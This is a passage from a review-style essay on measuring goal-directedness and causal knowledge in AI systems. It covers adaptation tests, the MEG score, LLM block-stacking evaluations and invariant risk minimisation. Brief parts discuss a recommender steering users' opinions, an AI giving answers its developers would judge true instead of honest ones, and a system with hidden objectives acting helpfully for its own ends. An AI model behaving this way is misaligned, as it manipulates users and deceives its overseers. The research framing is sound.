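Kenton and colleagues use the test to correct an earlier safety analysis. In 2021 Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, and other researchers proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers usually fit such a model to past users' clicks. If recommendations had changed those users' opinions differently, the predicted clicks would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. By this test, the recommender influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

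### Thermostats, reflexes and planners

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, even though this now makes the room colder, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the finished policy does not adapt but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

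A reflex is similar, in that a person blinks at a puff of air even after learning that every blink will bring another puff. Over many generations, evolution might weaken a reflex that had become harmful, so the species could pass a test that the reflex fails. MacDermott and colleagues cite Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a species may evolve warmer fur over thousands of years, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat.

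A planner passes the test without help from its designers. It works out the consequences of each available action and picks the one with the best consequences, so it changes its plan when it learns that they have changed. The kitchen robot that moves the pan after being told that somebody has swapped the gas lines is a planner in this sense, since it needs no practice on the altered stove. By this test, whether a system has goals depends on where its boundary is drawn, how long it has to adapt, and how it finds out about the change.

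### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The adaptation test gives a yes or no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction. A system's MEG is higher the better one can predict its decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

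An assumed goal doesn't say how competently the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every achievable level of success and, for each level, take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision D with |D| options, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max E[ log π′(D | pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ],

where pa_D is what the system observes, the average is over the behaviour of π, and π′ is whichever of these random policies predicts that behaviour best. Subtracting log(1/|D|) compares the prediction with a blind guess, so the score is never negative.

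In their example, a mouse smells whether a piece of cheese is on its left or its right, with equal chances, and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a blind guess it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice, and for another possible goal, gives:

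| Behaviour of the mouse | Score for getting the cheese | Score for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always runs towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Runs towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always runs away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always runs left | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score, because avoiding the cheese every time is as unlikely to be an accident as reaching it every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give this mouse a negative score instead. The mouse that always runs left gets the cheese half the time, but the cheese does not help predict the mouse's behaviour.

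In one test of the measure, an agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal, on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, while gusts of wind pushed it towards the drop. The more often an agent acted at random, the lower its score. An optimal agent's score also fell as the goal grew from one square to four, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the full one.

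MEG measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour under the observed conditions. The mouse scores 0.69 if it always runs to the cheese, even if it would keep making the same movements after the effects of its steps were reversed. Kenton and colleagues' test would show that it does not adapt. MEG also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so a language model's score for producing its own text would mean very little.

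### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

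GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random choices, and R_c is the result the model would achieve by making full use of its abilities.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Random pairs average 16 cm. If a model can measure blocks well enough to average 17.8 cm but only averages 17.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and could average at most 17 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average, although its towers are shorter than the first model's.

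Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. The models stacked simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, with three, four or five blocks in a task. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Each model did every task with 30 random seeds. It also did the subtasks separately, such as estimating the height of one block. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting to estimate how well the model would have done if it had performed every subtask as well as it did in isolation.

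| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Most models well short of full use of their abilities |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Several models at full use |
| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, despite random changes to 20% of actions and frequent distractions | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet close to full use |
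| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | Most models short of full use |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest overall. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The models failed mainly by stopping measurement too early. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, too close to show which block was taller given errors of about 1 cm.

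The models also underused their abilities in other ways. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a prescribed pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property.

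Long conversations can make language models less accurate, which could have explained the low scores. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so conversation length was not the main cause.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that measures once may be pursuing that goal very effectively. The score is also valid only if the model knows how to combine the subtasks. The logs suggested that the models did, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one. The results are weak evidence about current systems, because the models date from early 2025 or before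 and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Even if we know an agent's goal and have watched it for years, we may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues show this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. It always tries to maximise the share of patients with a good outcome, and it knows exactly how well each treatment works on its present patients. Their figures are as follows:

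| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Good outcome with A | Good outcome with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| High | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| All | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The labels "normal" and "high" are for illustration. If the AI cannot base its choice on blood pressure, it gives everybody B. Suppose it then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to normal. The 40% whose pressure was already normal will respond as before. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at normal pressure, so the AI may believe anything about them. It may expect B to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A in anywhere from 20% to 80%.

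The AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the table. An AI with the first model expects success rates of 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A, so it chooses B, while an AI with the second expects 0.4 for B and 0.8 for A, so it chooses A. Someone who observes the AI's past choices cannot tell which model it has.

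The AI's choice is easier to predict if the new conditions were already common. If 90% of the original patients had normal blood pressure and responded at the same rates, B would succeed in at least 90% of patients and A in at most 55%, so the AI would certainly choose B. At these rates, the choice is predictable if more than two thirds of the original patients had normal pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for when an observer can rule out a decision.

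This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem because the experimenter in the theorem sees what the agent does after every change, while the observer here sees its behaviour in only one environment. Real observers usually know less than the observer in this example, because they are also uncertain about the agent's goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI. Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which they cannot observe. An honest AI would give its own best estimate, while another might give the answer that the developers would judge to be true. Both earn the same reward as long as the developers' judgements are correct during training. This is one way an agent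 can learn a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

### Is the link true by definition?

If having a goal means adapting to changed consequences, then goal-directed systems are robust to some changes by definition. A critic could object that the link between the capacities follows from how they are defined and is not a discovery. The definitions in use are open to this objection. In their post, MacDermott and colleagues measure an agent's robustness by the environmental changes it adapts to appropriately, and they list robustness as one of the dimensions of agency. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from distribution shifts to policies.

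The objection is correct about the claim that all goal-directed systems are sensitive to causes. Under this definition, a system that ignored every change in the effects of its actions would not count as goal-directed, so the claim follows from the meaning of "goal" and is not a finding about AI.

The definition of a goal requires far less of an agent than the theorem on distribution shifts does. Mr Jones passes the adaptation test if he stops watering after planting a different grass. This shows that he expects water to help one variety and not the other, but not how much he thinks it helps or whether he knows why the soil dries out. The theorem applies only to agents that keep regret low after a very wide range of changes, and the definition does not guarantee that any system can do this.

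Deriving a causal model from good choices is also a substantive step, because the definition refers only to policies, while the theorem recovers the probabilities of variables that the agent neither observes nor tries to guess. The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best under every distribution, which is not part of the definition.

The theorem on multi-step goals avoids the objection more completely, because its environment never changes and it measures competence by success. In its negative counterpart, a robot that is optimal for every goal on a stove can still lack the information it needs when somebody removes the bulb. This gap could not exist if robustness and the pursuit of goals were linked only by definition.

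### Goals as internal states

On a rival view, a goal is something inside a system that produces its behaviour. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an agent as a system whose internal architecture gives it a set of capacities, each a matter of degree. The system represents its surroundings, has goals or a value function, and directs resources such as energy towards them. It also forms expectations, makes decisions, plans and learns, all more or less independently. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, so Chai and Railton accept it as a simple agent. They also accept a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, but not a grain of sand that happens to drift along the larva's path.

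The two views classify some cases differently. A completely paralysed person can have goals on the internal view, but MacDermott and colleagues' post excludes such a person from its use of "agent" because they have no choice of action. A huge table that lists the right action after every possible change would pass the adaptation test, although nothing in it represents an outcome as desirable.

The internal view is still circular, but in a different place. Chai and Railton's agents form expectations by combining what they represent with what they value, so a fully developed agent has some kind of predictive model by definition. Robustness becomes a separate question, because a robot that plans carefully with a wrong map has a goal even though it may fail in every new building.

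Internal goals are also hard to find. MacDermott and colleagues thought in 2024 that examining a network's internal workings might show which goals it would keep under distribution shift, but they considered the methods too immature. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes a weaker sign of the right goals as systems improve, because a system with other objectives may behave helpfully when this serves them. This makes the need for methods of examining internal workings more pressing.

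*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) rejects both approaches. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MEG, and argues that researchers who look for goals inside a model are searching for objectives that nobody has specified. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The sprinkler example does not support so strong a conclusion. Two testers who agree on the variables, the changes and how Mr Jones learns of them will get the same result. But testers may disagree about whether to include the colour of the grass as a variable, and the test cannot settle that.

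## How a system gains causal knowledge by acting, watching and reading

Mr Jones may have learned that his new grass needs no water by leaving the sprinkler off, by watching a neighbour's lawn or by reading the seed packet. The theorems about robust agents and agents with many goals apply however an agent got its information. But acting gives an agent the results of interventions, watching gives it correlations, and reading gives it what other people found by either method.

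### Acting

A robot that turns a knob and looks at the burner has run a small experiment. The result shows the knob's effect as long as the robot's reason for turning it doesn't affect the burner in some other way. Suppose the robot cooks only when the householder is at home, and the householder opens the gas main on arriving and closes it on leaving. The knob has always worked when the robot turned it, but the burner will not light if someone asks the robot to start dinner before the householder gets home.

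Pursuing a goal can give a system a reason to experiment. Suppose developers train a robot in thousands of kitchens, each with four unlabelled knobs, one of which controls the burner, and reward it only for boiling water. The best policy is to try the knobs, remember which one worked and use it from then on. By learning this policy, the robot learns how to gain causal knowledge without being rewarded for it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning agents learned to discover and exploit the causal structure of their surroundings by intervening on them.

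The same reward can also end the search too early. Suppose the left knob lights the burner with probability 0.7 and the right knob with probability 0.9. A robot tries each once and from then on turns whichever has the higher success rate so far. With probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, the left knob works on its first try and the right one fails. The left knob's success rate can then never fall to zero, so the robot never touches the right knob again, even if the left one breaks. Occasional random tries would prevent this, though some of them would fail to light the burner. A robot rewarded only for boiling water also gets no reward for finding out what the oven dial does. Richens and colleagues showed that even achieving every goal in an unchanging environment does not require knowing how variables that change at the same time affect one another.

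Some world models predict the next frames of a video from an action. Developers often train them on fixed recordings, in which some actions rarely occur in some scenes. *OnlineWM* (2026) instead connects the model to a simulator, looks for actions whose effects the model predicts badly, and trains it further on those cases. The paper reports that existing models then responded more accurately to actions and produced better images, including for rare combinations of action and scene. Because the simulator supplies the correct answers, a model can learn real causes this way only where the simulator represents them accurately.

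### Watching

Correlations alone do not determine the direction of causation, but extra assumptions can. Suppose X is pure noise with variance 1, and Y is 2X plus its own noise, also with variance 1. Y then has variance 5. In any linear system of two variables with equally strong noise, the cause varies less than the effect, so an observer who knows that the system is linear and the noise is equal can infer the direction from the data. Lampinen and colleagues cite this as one of the few cases in which observation is enough. The rule fails if the assumption is false. If X had variance 9 and Y were X/2 plus noise with variance 1, Y would have variance 3.25, and the observer would wrongly conclude that Y causes X.

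Watching several environments can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose a disease raises the chance of fever from 10% to 80% at each of two hospitals. A tenth of the patients have the disease at the first hospital, and half have it at the second. A patient with a fever then has the disease with probability 0.47 at the first hospital and 0.89 at the second. If fever caused the disease, both the frequency of fever and its effect on the disease would have to differ between the hospitals, in exactly the way that keeps the chance of fever with and without the disease constant. An observer who assumes that such coincidences do not happen can rule out that fever causes the disease.

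Causal representation learning extends this idea to raw data such as images, where nobody has defined the variables in advance. The system learns a representation, a function that turns the raw input into features, and training favours features that behave in some respect the same way in every environment. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, point out that the right condition depends on the causal structure. They distinguish three structures and illustrate them with hospital data:

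| Kind of feature | What should stay the same across hospitals | Does fever meet this condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, which the disease causes | How common the features are among patients with the same diagnosis | Yes (0.80 at both with the disease, 0.10 at both without) |
| Biomarkers, which share a genetic cause with the disease | How likely the disease is in patients with the same features | No (0.47 and 0.89) |
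| Vital signs, which depend on the disease and on unrecorded severity | How common the features are overall | No (0.17 and 0.45) |

Enforcing the wrong condition makes a system's predictions worse. For example, to make its features equally common at both hospitals, a system would have to ignore fever, which helps predict the disease. Behnam and Wang show that features that predict well can meet the condition that belongs to the true structure, but not the wrong conditions. They use this to prove that the true structure is identifiable. With enough data, a method that searches for the condition with the smallest violation will find it.

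The proof assumes that the true structure is one of the three and that the environments differ enough. If the disease were equally common at both hospitals, fever would meet all three conditions, and nobody could tell which structure was the true one. The result also identifies only the type of structure, not a full causal model from which one could calculate what a drug would do.

Some researchers hope that enough data will make such assumptions unnecessary. They have found that large networks trained on different data represent the world in increasingly similar ways, and suggest that the networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, replies that observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, so agreement among networks trained only on observations doesn't show that any of them represents the causes correctly.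 Thomas allows that the conclusion might change if training included interventions.

### Watching others act

Other agents' actions are interventions too, but an observer may be unable to separate their effects. Suppose two kitchen robots always push a heavy trolley together, on a signal the observer cannot see, and only one of them is strong enough to move it. The observer cannot tell which one, because neither robot ever pushes alone. If each robot independently ignored the signal in 20% of steps and chose between pushing and resting with equal probability, exactly one robot would push in 18% of steps, and the observer could soon tell which one moves the trolley.

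Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied this with simulated teams. The agents had to open two doors in the right order, reach shared goals without colliding, or pass each other in a narrow corridor. Ghosh proves that the effect of one agent's action aⁱ on the next state s′ can be computed from demonstrations as

P(s′ | do(aⁱ), h) = Σ P(s′ | aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ, h) P(a⁻ⁱ | h),

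where a⁻ⁱ stands for the other agents' actions and h for the history so far. Like the adjustment for severity in the drug example, the formula averages over something that would otherwise mislead. It assumes that the agents' hidden intentions affect the next state only through their actions. It also needs data on every relevant combination of actions, and perfectly coordinated experts do not provide these data.

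Ghosh therefore mixed random actions into the demonstrations, at rates of up to 99%, and trained networks to predict the next state. The more random the demonstrations, the better the networks predicted what would happen when the agents followed a very different, adversarial policy. In the navigation task, the prediction error fell by a factor of up to about 100. A standard causal discovery algorithm also recovered more accurate causal graphs from the more random data.

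Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs made better predictions (a rank correlation of 0.62). But the correlation disappeared among models trained with the same amount of randomness, and a network without a graph did equally well. The randomness was a confounder that improved both the graphs and the predictions. This counts against the architectural claim that engineers have to build in a causal component, at least where the data are rich enough. The graph did help in some cases where the network saw only part of the state, and a wrong graph was worse than none.

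Random actions did not prepare the networks for a rearranged space. When Ghosh changed the layout, errors grew by a factor of 1.9 for networks trained on the least random data and 5.3 for those trained on the most random. This difference may be partly because the networks trained on random data had made smaller errors in the original layout. Randomness can also prevent the behaviour the observer needs to see, as when agents that often moved at random in the narrow corridor had trouble cooperating at all.

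### Reading

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can gain causal knowledge from text. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that it can only recite such knowledge. They compare two ways of learning that it gets colder with altitude. A scientist can infer this from temperature readings taken on many mountains, whereas a language model can repeat an encyclopaedia article. In their view, only the scientist's way counts as understanding.

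Zečević and colleagues also explain that a model that only recites can answer causal questions correctly, even though correlations do not determine causes, because its data can include causal facts. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, presumably because wealth increases both. Suppose half of all countries are rich, and each rich country tosses one coin to decide whether it eats a lot of chocolate and another to decide whether it has many laureates, while poor countries have neither. Half of the chocolate-eating countries then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter. A learner cannot know this from the statistics alone, but can work it out if it has also read that wealth drives both. Zečević and colleagues use the term "meta" for a causal model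 that generates such causal statements about another system.

They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. They have not proved this, and they say two of the three steps a proof would need are arguably infeasible. In their own tests, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains among invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". This doesn't easily fit the conjecture, because GPT-4 can't have read any facts about these things, though it may have seen similar questions.

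People also learn much of what they know about causes from others. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that a trusted teacher's description can be as useful as a demonstration. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), the causal claims in scientific writing follow real causes because the writers understood them, so text could teach a language model about causes it has never tested. This knowledge depends on the writers' accuracy, and Zečević and colleagues rightly object that a model trained on a great deal of text also learns falsehoods. A model that only reads must rely on other texts to correct these errors, while a robot that has read the manual for the wrong stove can also discover the mistake by turning a knob.

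Recited causal facts are still causal information, so the parrot argument doesn't refute the informational claim. Zečević and colleagues themselves count a model as causal on a question about an intervention if it answers correctly, wherever the answer came from. The important disagreement is whether a system trained only on records can handle causal structures absent from those records.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

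Lampinen and colleagues tested this directly. They point out that passive training data need not be purely observational, because reading about an experiment's results does not reduce them to correlations. Text contains many descriptions of interventions and their outcomes, such as scientific articles and accounts of how somebody fixed a program.

Lampinen and colleagues' simplest environment has five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changes in every episode. An agent first has five steps to experiment, in each of which it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees how the others change. It then learns which variable to maximise and chooses an intervention. The researchers generated records of an expert that intervened on every variable in turn and then used the results to choose the best action. They trained a neural network only to imitate these records, so it never intervened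 itself during training.

The training records covered 1,277 graph structures, but D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, the strongest influence on E ran through D. An agent that had only memorised which variables affect which would never change D to increase E, but the trained agent earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched two simple rules of thumb or two strategies based on correlations. In another version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the agent also experimented correctly on sets of variables it had never seen tested together.

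This ability depended on how many graph structures the agent saw in training. With 428 it generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting. Agents also did much worse in the tests if they could only observe the variables instead of experimenting on them. Passive training had taught them how to find out about causes, but they still had to intervene to learn the causes in a new graph.

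Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game, the model had to change objects and observe the results to find out whether unusual colours, shapes or textures earned a reward. It saw four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, then played a game in which the third did. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had chosen the best of ten possible sets of examples for each condition, so the result shows what the model could do with well-chosen examples.

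These findings refute the general claim that passive training can teach a system only the causal structures it has seen. They do not show that passive training is as good as acting, because the graphs were tiny, the expert was close to perfect, and the records contained exactly the experiments the agent needed to imitate.

### When experimental and observational evidence conflict

A system that cannot experiment may still be given the results of other people's experiments. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) found that a small language model can ignore such results when correlations contradict them. Xun trained models from scratch on artificial worlds and tested them on 50 worlds in which a hidden confounder reverses the correlation, as severity does in the drug example. Raising X increases Y, but the two are negatively correlated. The model is given four records from a world and must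 predict Y for various settings of X.

Making more of the training questions about interventions did not help the model get the direction right when the four records were all observational. Xun then trained models entirely on questions about interventions, with different kinds of records in front of each question:

| Records shown to the model | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
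|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The errors in the first row are unsurprising, because observations alone don't reveal the effect in these worlds. The errors in the second row are more informative, because two of the four records were experiments on X. When Xun deleted the observations from this model's input without retraining it, the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. With the observations left in and the number of experiments doubled, it gave only 4 correct answers out of 8. The model could use experimental evidence, but it followed the correlations when the input also contained observations.

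This preprint by one researcher covers small models trained on numbers, and it does not show that large models trained on ordinary text do the same. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still got the direction wrong in 32% of worlds with mixed records, compared with 6% when given only experiments.

### Mistaking one's own outputs for evidence

A system that learns by imitation can make a different mistake when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from those before it, is trained on records of the expert's choices and learns that whoever opens a box finds a prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at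 random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The prize's location is a confounder because it determines both the expert's choice and the outcome. The model's own choice does not depend on the location, so it is an intervention and gives no information about where the prize is.

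The delusion can survive contrary evidence. In another example, a gambling machine has five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other given arm, should fall to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own pull as if the expert had chosen it, which multiplies the odds by six, so they end up doubling. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls in which the model made this mistake, and in two of them it settled on a wrong arm. In three runs where the model treated its pulls as interventions, it found the best arm every time.

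The same problem arises when a language model's own earlier sentences become part of the text it continues. The model may guess a fact and then treat the guess as evidence that the writer knew it. If developers later train on text these models produced, the training will reinforce the models' mistakes.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is a training method they call counterfactual teaching. After the model chooses an action, an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the model's own action stays in the history. Over many tasks, the model learns to infer the hidden facts only from the results of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

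This requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices, which recordings do not provide. If the model pulls arm 3 where the recorded expert pulled arm 1, the recording doesn't contain what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with arm 3 may come from a machine with a different best arm. More recordings do not solve the problem, so Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from them requires assumptions about the hidden facts.

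Lampinen and colleagues' agents could learn from recordings because the recordings included the experiments their expert used to discover the causal structure, so the agents saw the evidence for a fact before the expert acted on it. In the game with the boxes, the record leaves out the expert's reason for choosing a box. Ordinary text contains both kinds of case, since writers sometimes explain how they know something and sometimes just state it. Lampinen and colleagues expect language models that also get feedback on their own outputs (active training) to develop more robust causal strategies than models that only imitate.

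## Cases where one capacity appears without another

Many real systems show one of the three capacities without another. Some predictors stay accurate in new settings without identifying causes, and some causal models adapt slowly. Some agents skilfully pursue the wrong goal, and some programs calculate the effects of interventions but pursue no goal. A few of these cases refute a claim about how the capacities depend on one another. Others only look like counterexamples, because they do not meet the claim's conditions.

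### The argument for predicting from causes

Researchers often test robustness by training a predictor on data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, and measuring its accuracy in a new one. Many expected a predictor to do best if it used only the causes of what it predicts, because a causal mechanism should stay the same when other things change, while a coincidental correlation may disappear.

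Rojas-Carulla (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that if some features have the same relation to the target in every environment, using only these features is optimal in an adversarial setting, where the new environment may be the worst one possible for the predictor.

Fokoué makes a stronger claim, that any algorithm with guaranteed performance in new environments must encode causal structure. His proof treats every feature with an unchanging relation to the target as a cause, but some such features are not causes. In a thousand kitchens with working indicator lamps, the lamp reliably shows that the burner is lit, but it does not light the burner. A robot that relies on the lamp is robust to all the differences between these kitchens, and fails only if the set is expanded to include a kitchen with a broken lamp.

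### Training for invariance

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed a training method, IRM, that looks for invariant features in raw data such as images, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. The model must classify each digit as below 5 or not. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

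Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training data. If the two training environments are equally large, colour matches the label 85% of the time in training, so the model that makes the fewest mistakes there follows the colour. That model is right 10% of the time in the test. A model that used only shape would be right 75% of the time in both training and the test.

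IRM divides the predictor into a representation Φ of the picture and a classifier β that makes a prediction from it. It then solves

min over Φ and β of Σ Rᵉ(Φ, β), where β must also minimise Rᵉ(Φ, β) in each training environment e separately.

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. Colour fails the condition because the best classifier would be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, whereas shape meets it with 75% in both. The error measure has to account for confidence, because if it only counted mistakes, "follow the colour" would be the best rule in both training environments. In practice, developers replace the strict condition with a penalty that grows as β moves away from the best classifier for each environment.

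In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeds. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relations of dₑ others vary. If the data are a linear mixture of these features and there are more than dₑ training environments, IRM finds the best invariant predictor. With dₑ environments or fewer, it relies on the unstable features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant one.

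Suppose a disease raises laboratory reading A by 2 units and reading B by 1 at one training hospital, and A by 1 and B by 2 at another, with equal random noise in both readings. Neither reading passes the IRM condition alone, but their sum does because it rises by 3 at both hospitals, even though the disease may affect neither reading at the next hospital. A third training hospital where the disease raised both readings by 2 would solve the problem, because no weighted sum of A and B would then rise equally at all three. Photographs have far more than two unstable features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect many more such features than environments.

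For data that are not a linear mixture, a predictor can provably come close to minimising the penalised objective and behave like the best invariant predictor in training, yet make the same predictions as an ordinarily trained one on almost every case from a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy falls almost to zero.

These results show that IRM often fails to find the stable features, even though the predictor that uses exactly those features has the best worst-case performance in this model. The model's equations are the same whether the stable features cause the label or the label causes them, so stability and causation are separate properties even in the theory behind IRM.

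### How well ordinary training does

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets. They hid one environment at a time, tried 20 settings of each method, and repeated the whole study three times, which required 45,900 neural networks. They concluded that carefully implemented ERM matches the state of the art. On four datasets, its average accuracy in the hidden environments was higher than the best published result:

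| Dataset | Difference between environments | Best earlier result | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | Style, such as photo or sketch | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Collection the photo comes from | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | Style of the picture | 65.5% | 67.5% |

On several of these datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier researchers, which may explain part of the improvement. They also randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training pictures, except on the digit datasets. Random recolouring is an intervention, and it gives the network the causal knowledge that changing an object's colour doesn't change what the object is. On Colored MNIST, which tests whether a network learns to ignore colour, recolouring would have made colour useless as a cue. Because the designers supplied some causal information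 in this way, the success of ERM counts more against special training methods than against the need for such information.

A model can also match the best methods without being robust. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that empirical risk minimization (ERM) averaged 46.1% accuracy on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animals, and 51.5% on Colored MNIST. In another of the paper's tests, where a misleading cue reversed, ERM achieved 21.1% and invariant risk minimization (IRM) 21.5%. Twelve other methods achieved between 20.3% and 27.6%, while the paper's own method achieved 59.9%.

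Later studies found a similar pattern. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods only match ERM on WILDS, another benchmark, while its own causally motivated method does better on almost all the datasets. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) presents a method based on assumptions about the causal graph. The method was competitive on average and had the highest accuracy in the worst environment, where the theory predicts an advantage. Each paper tested its own method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

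### Causal features against all features

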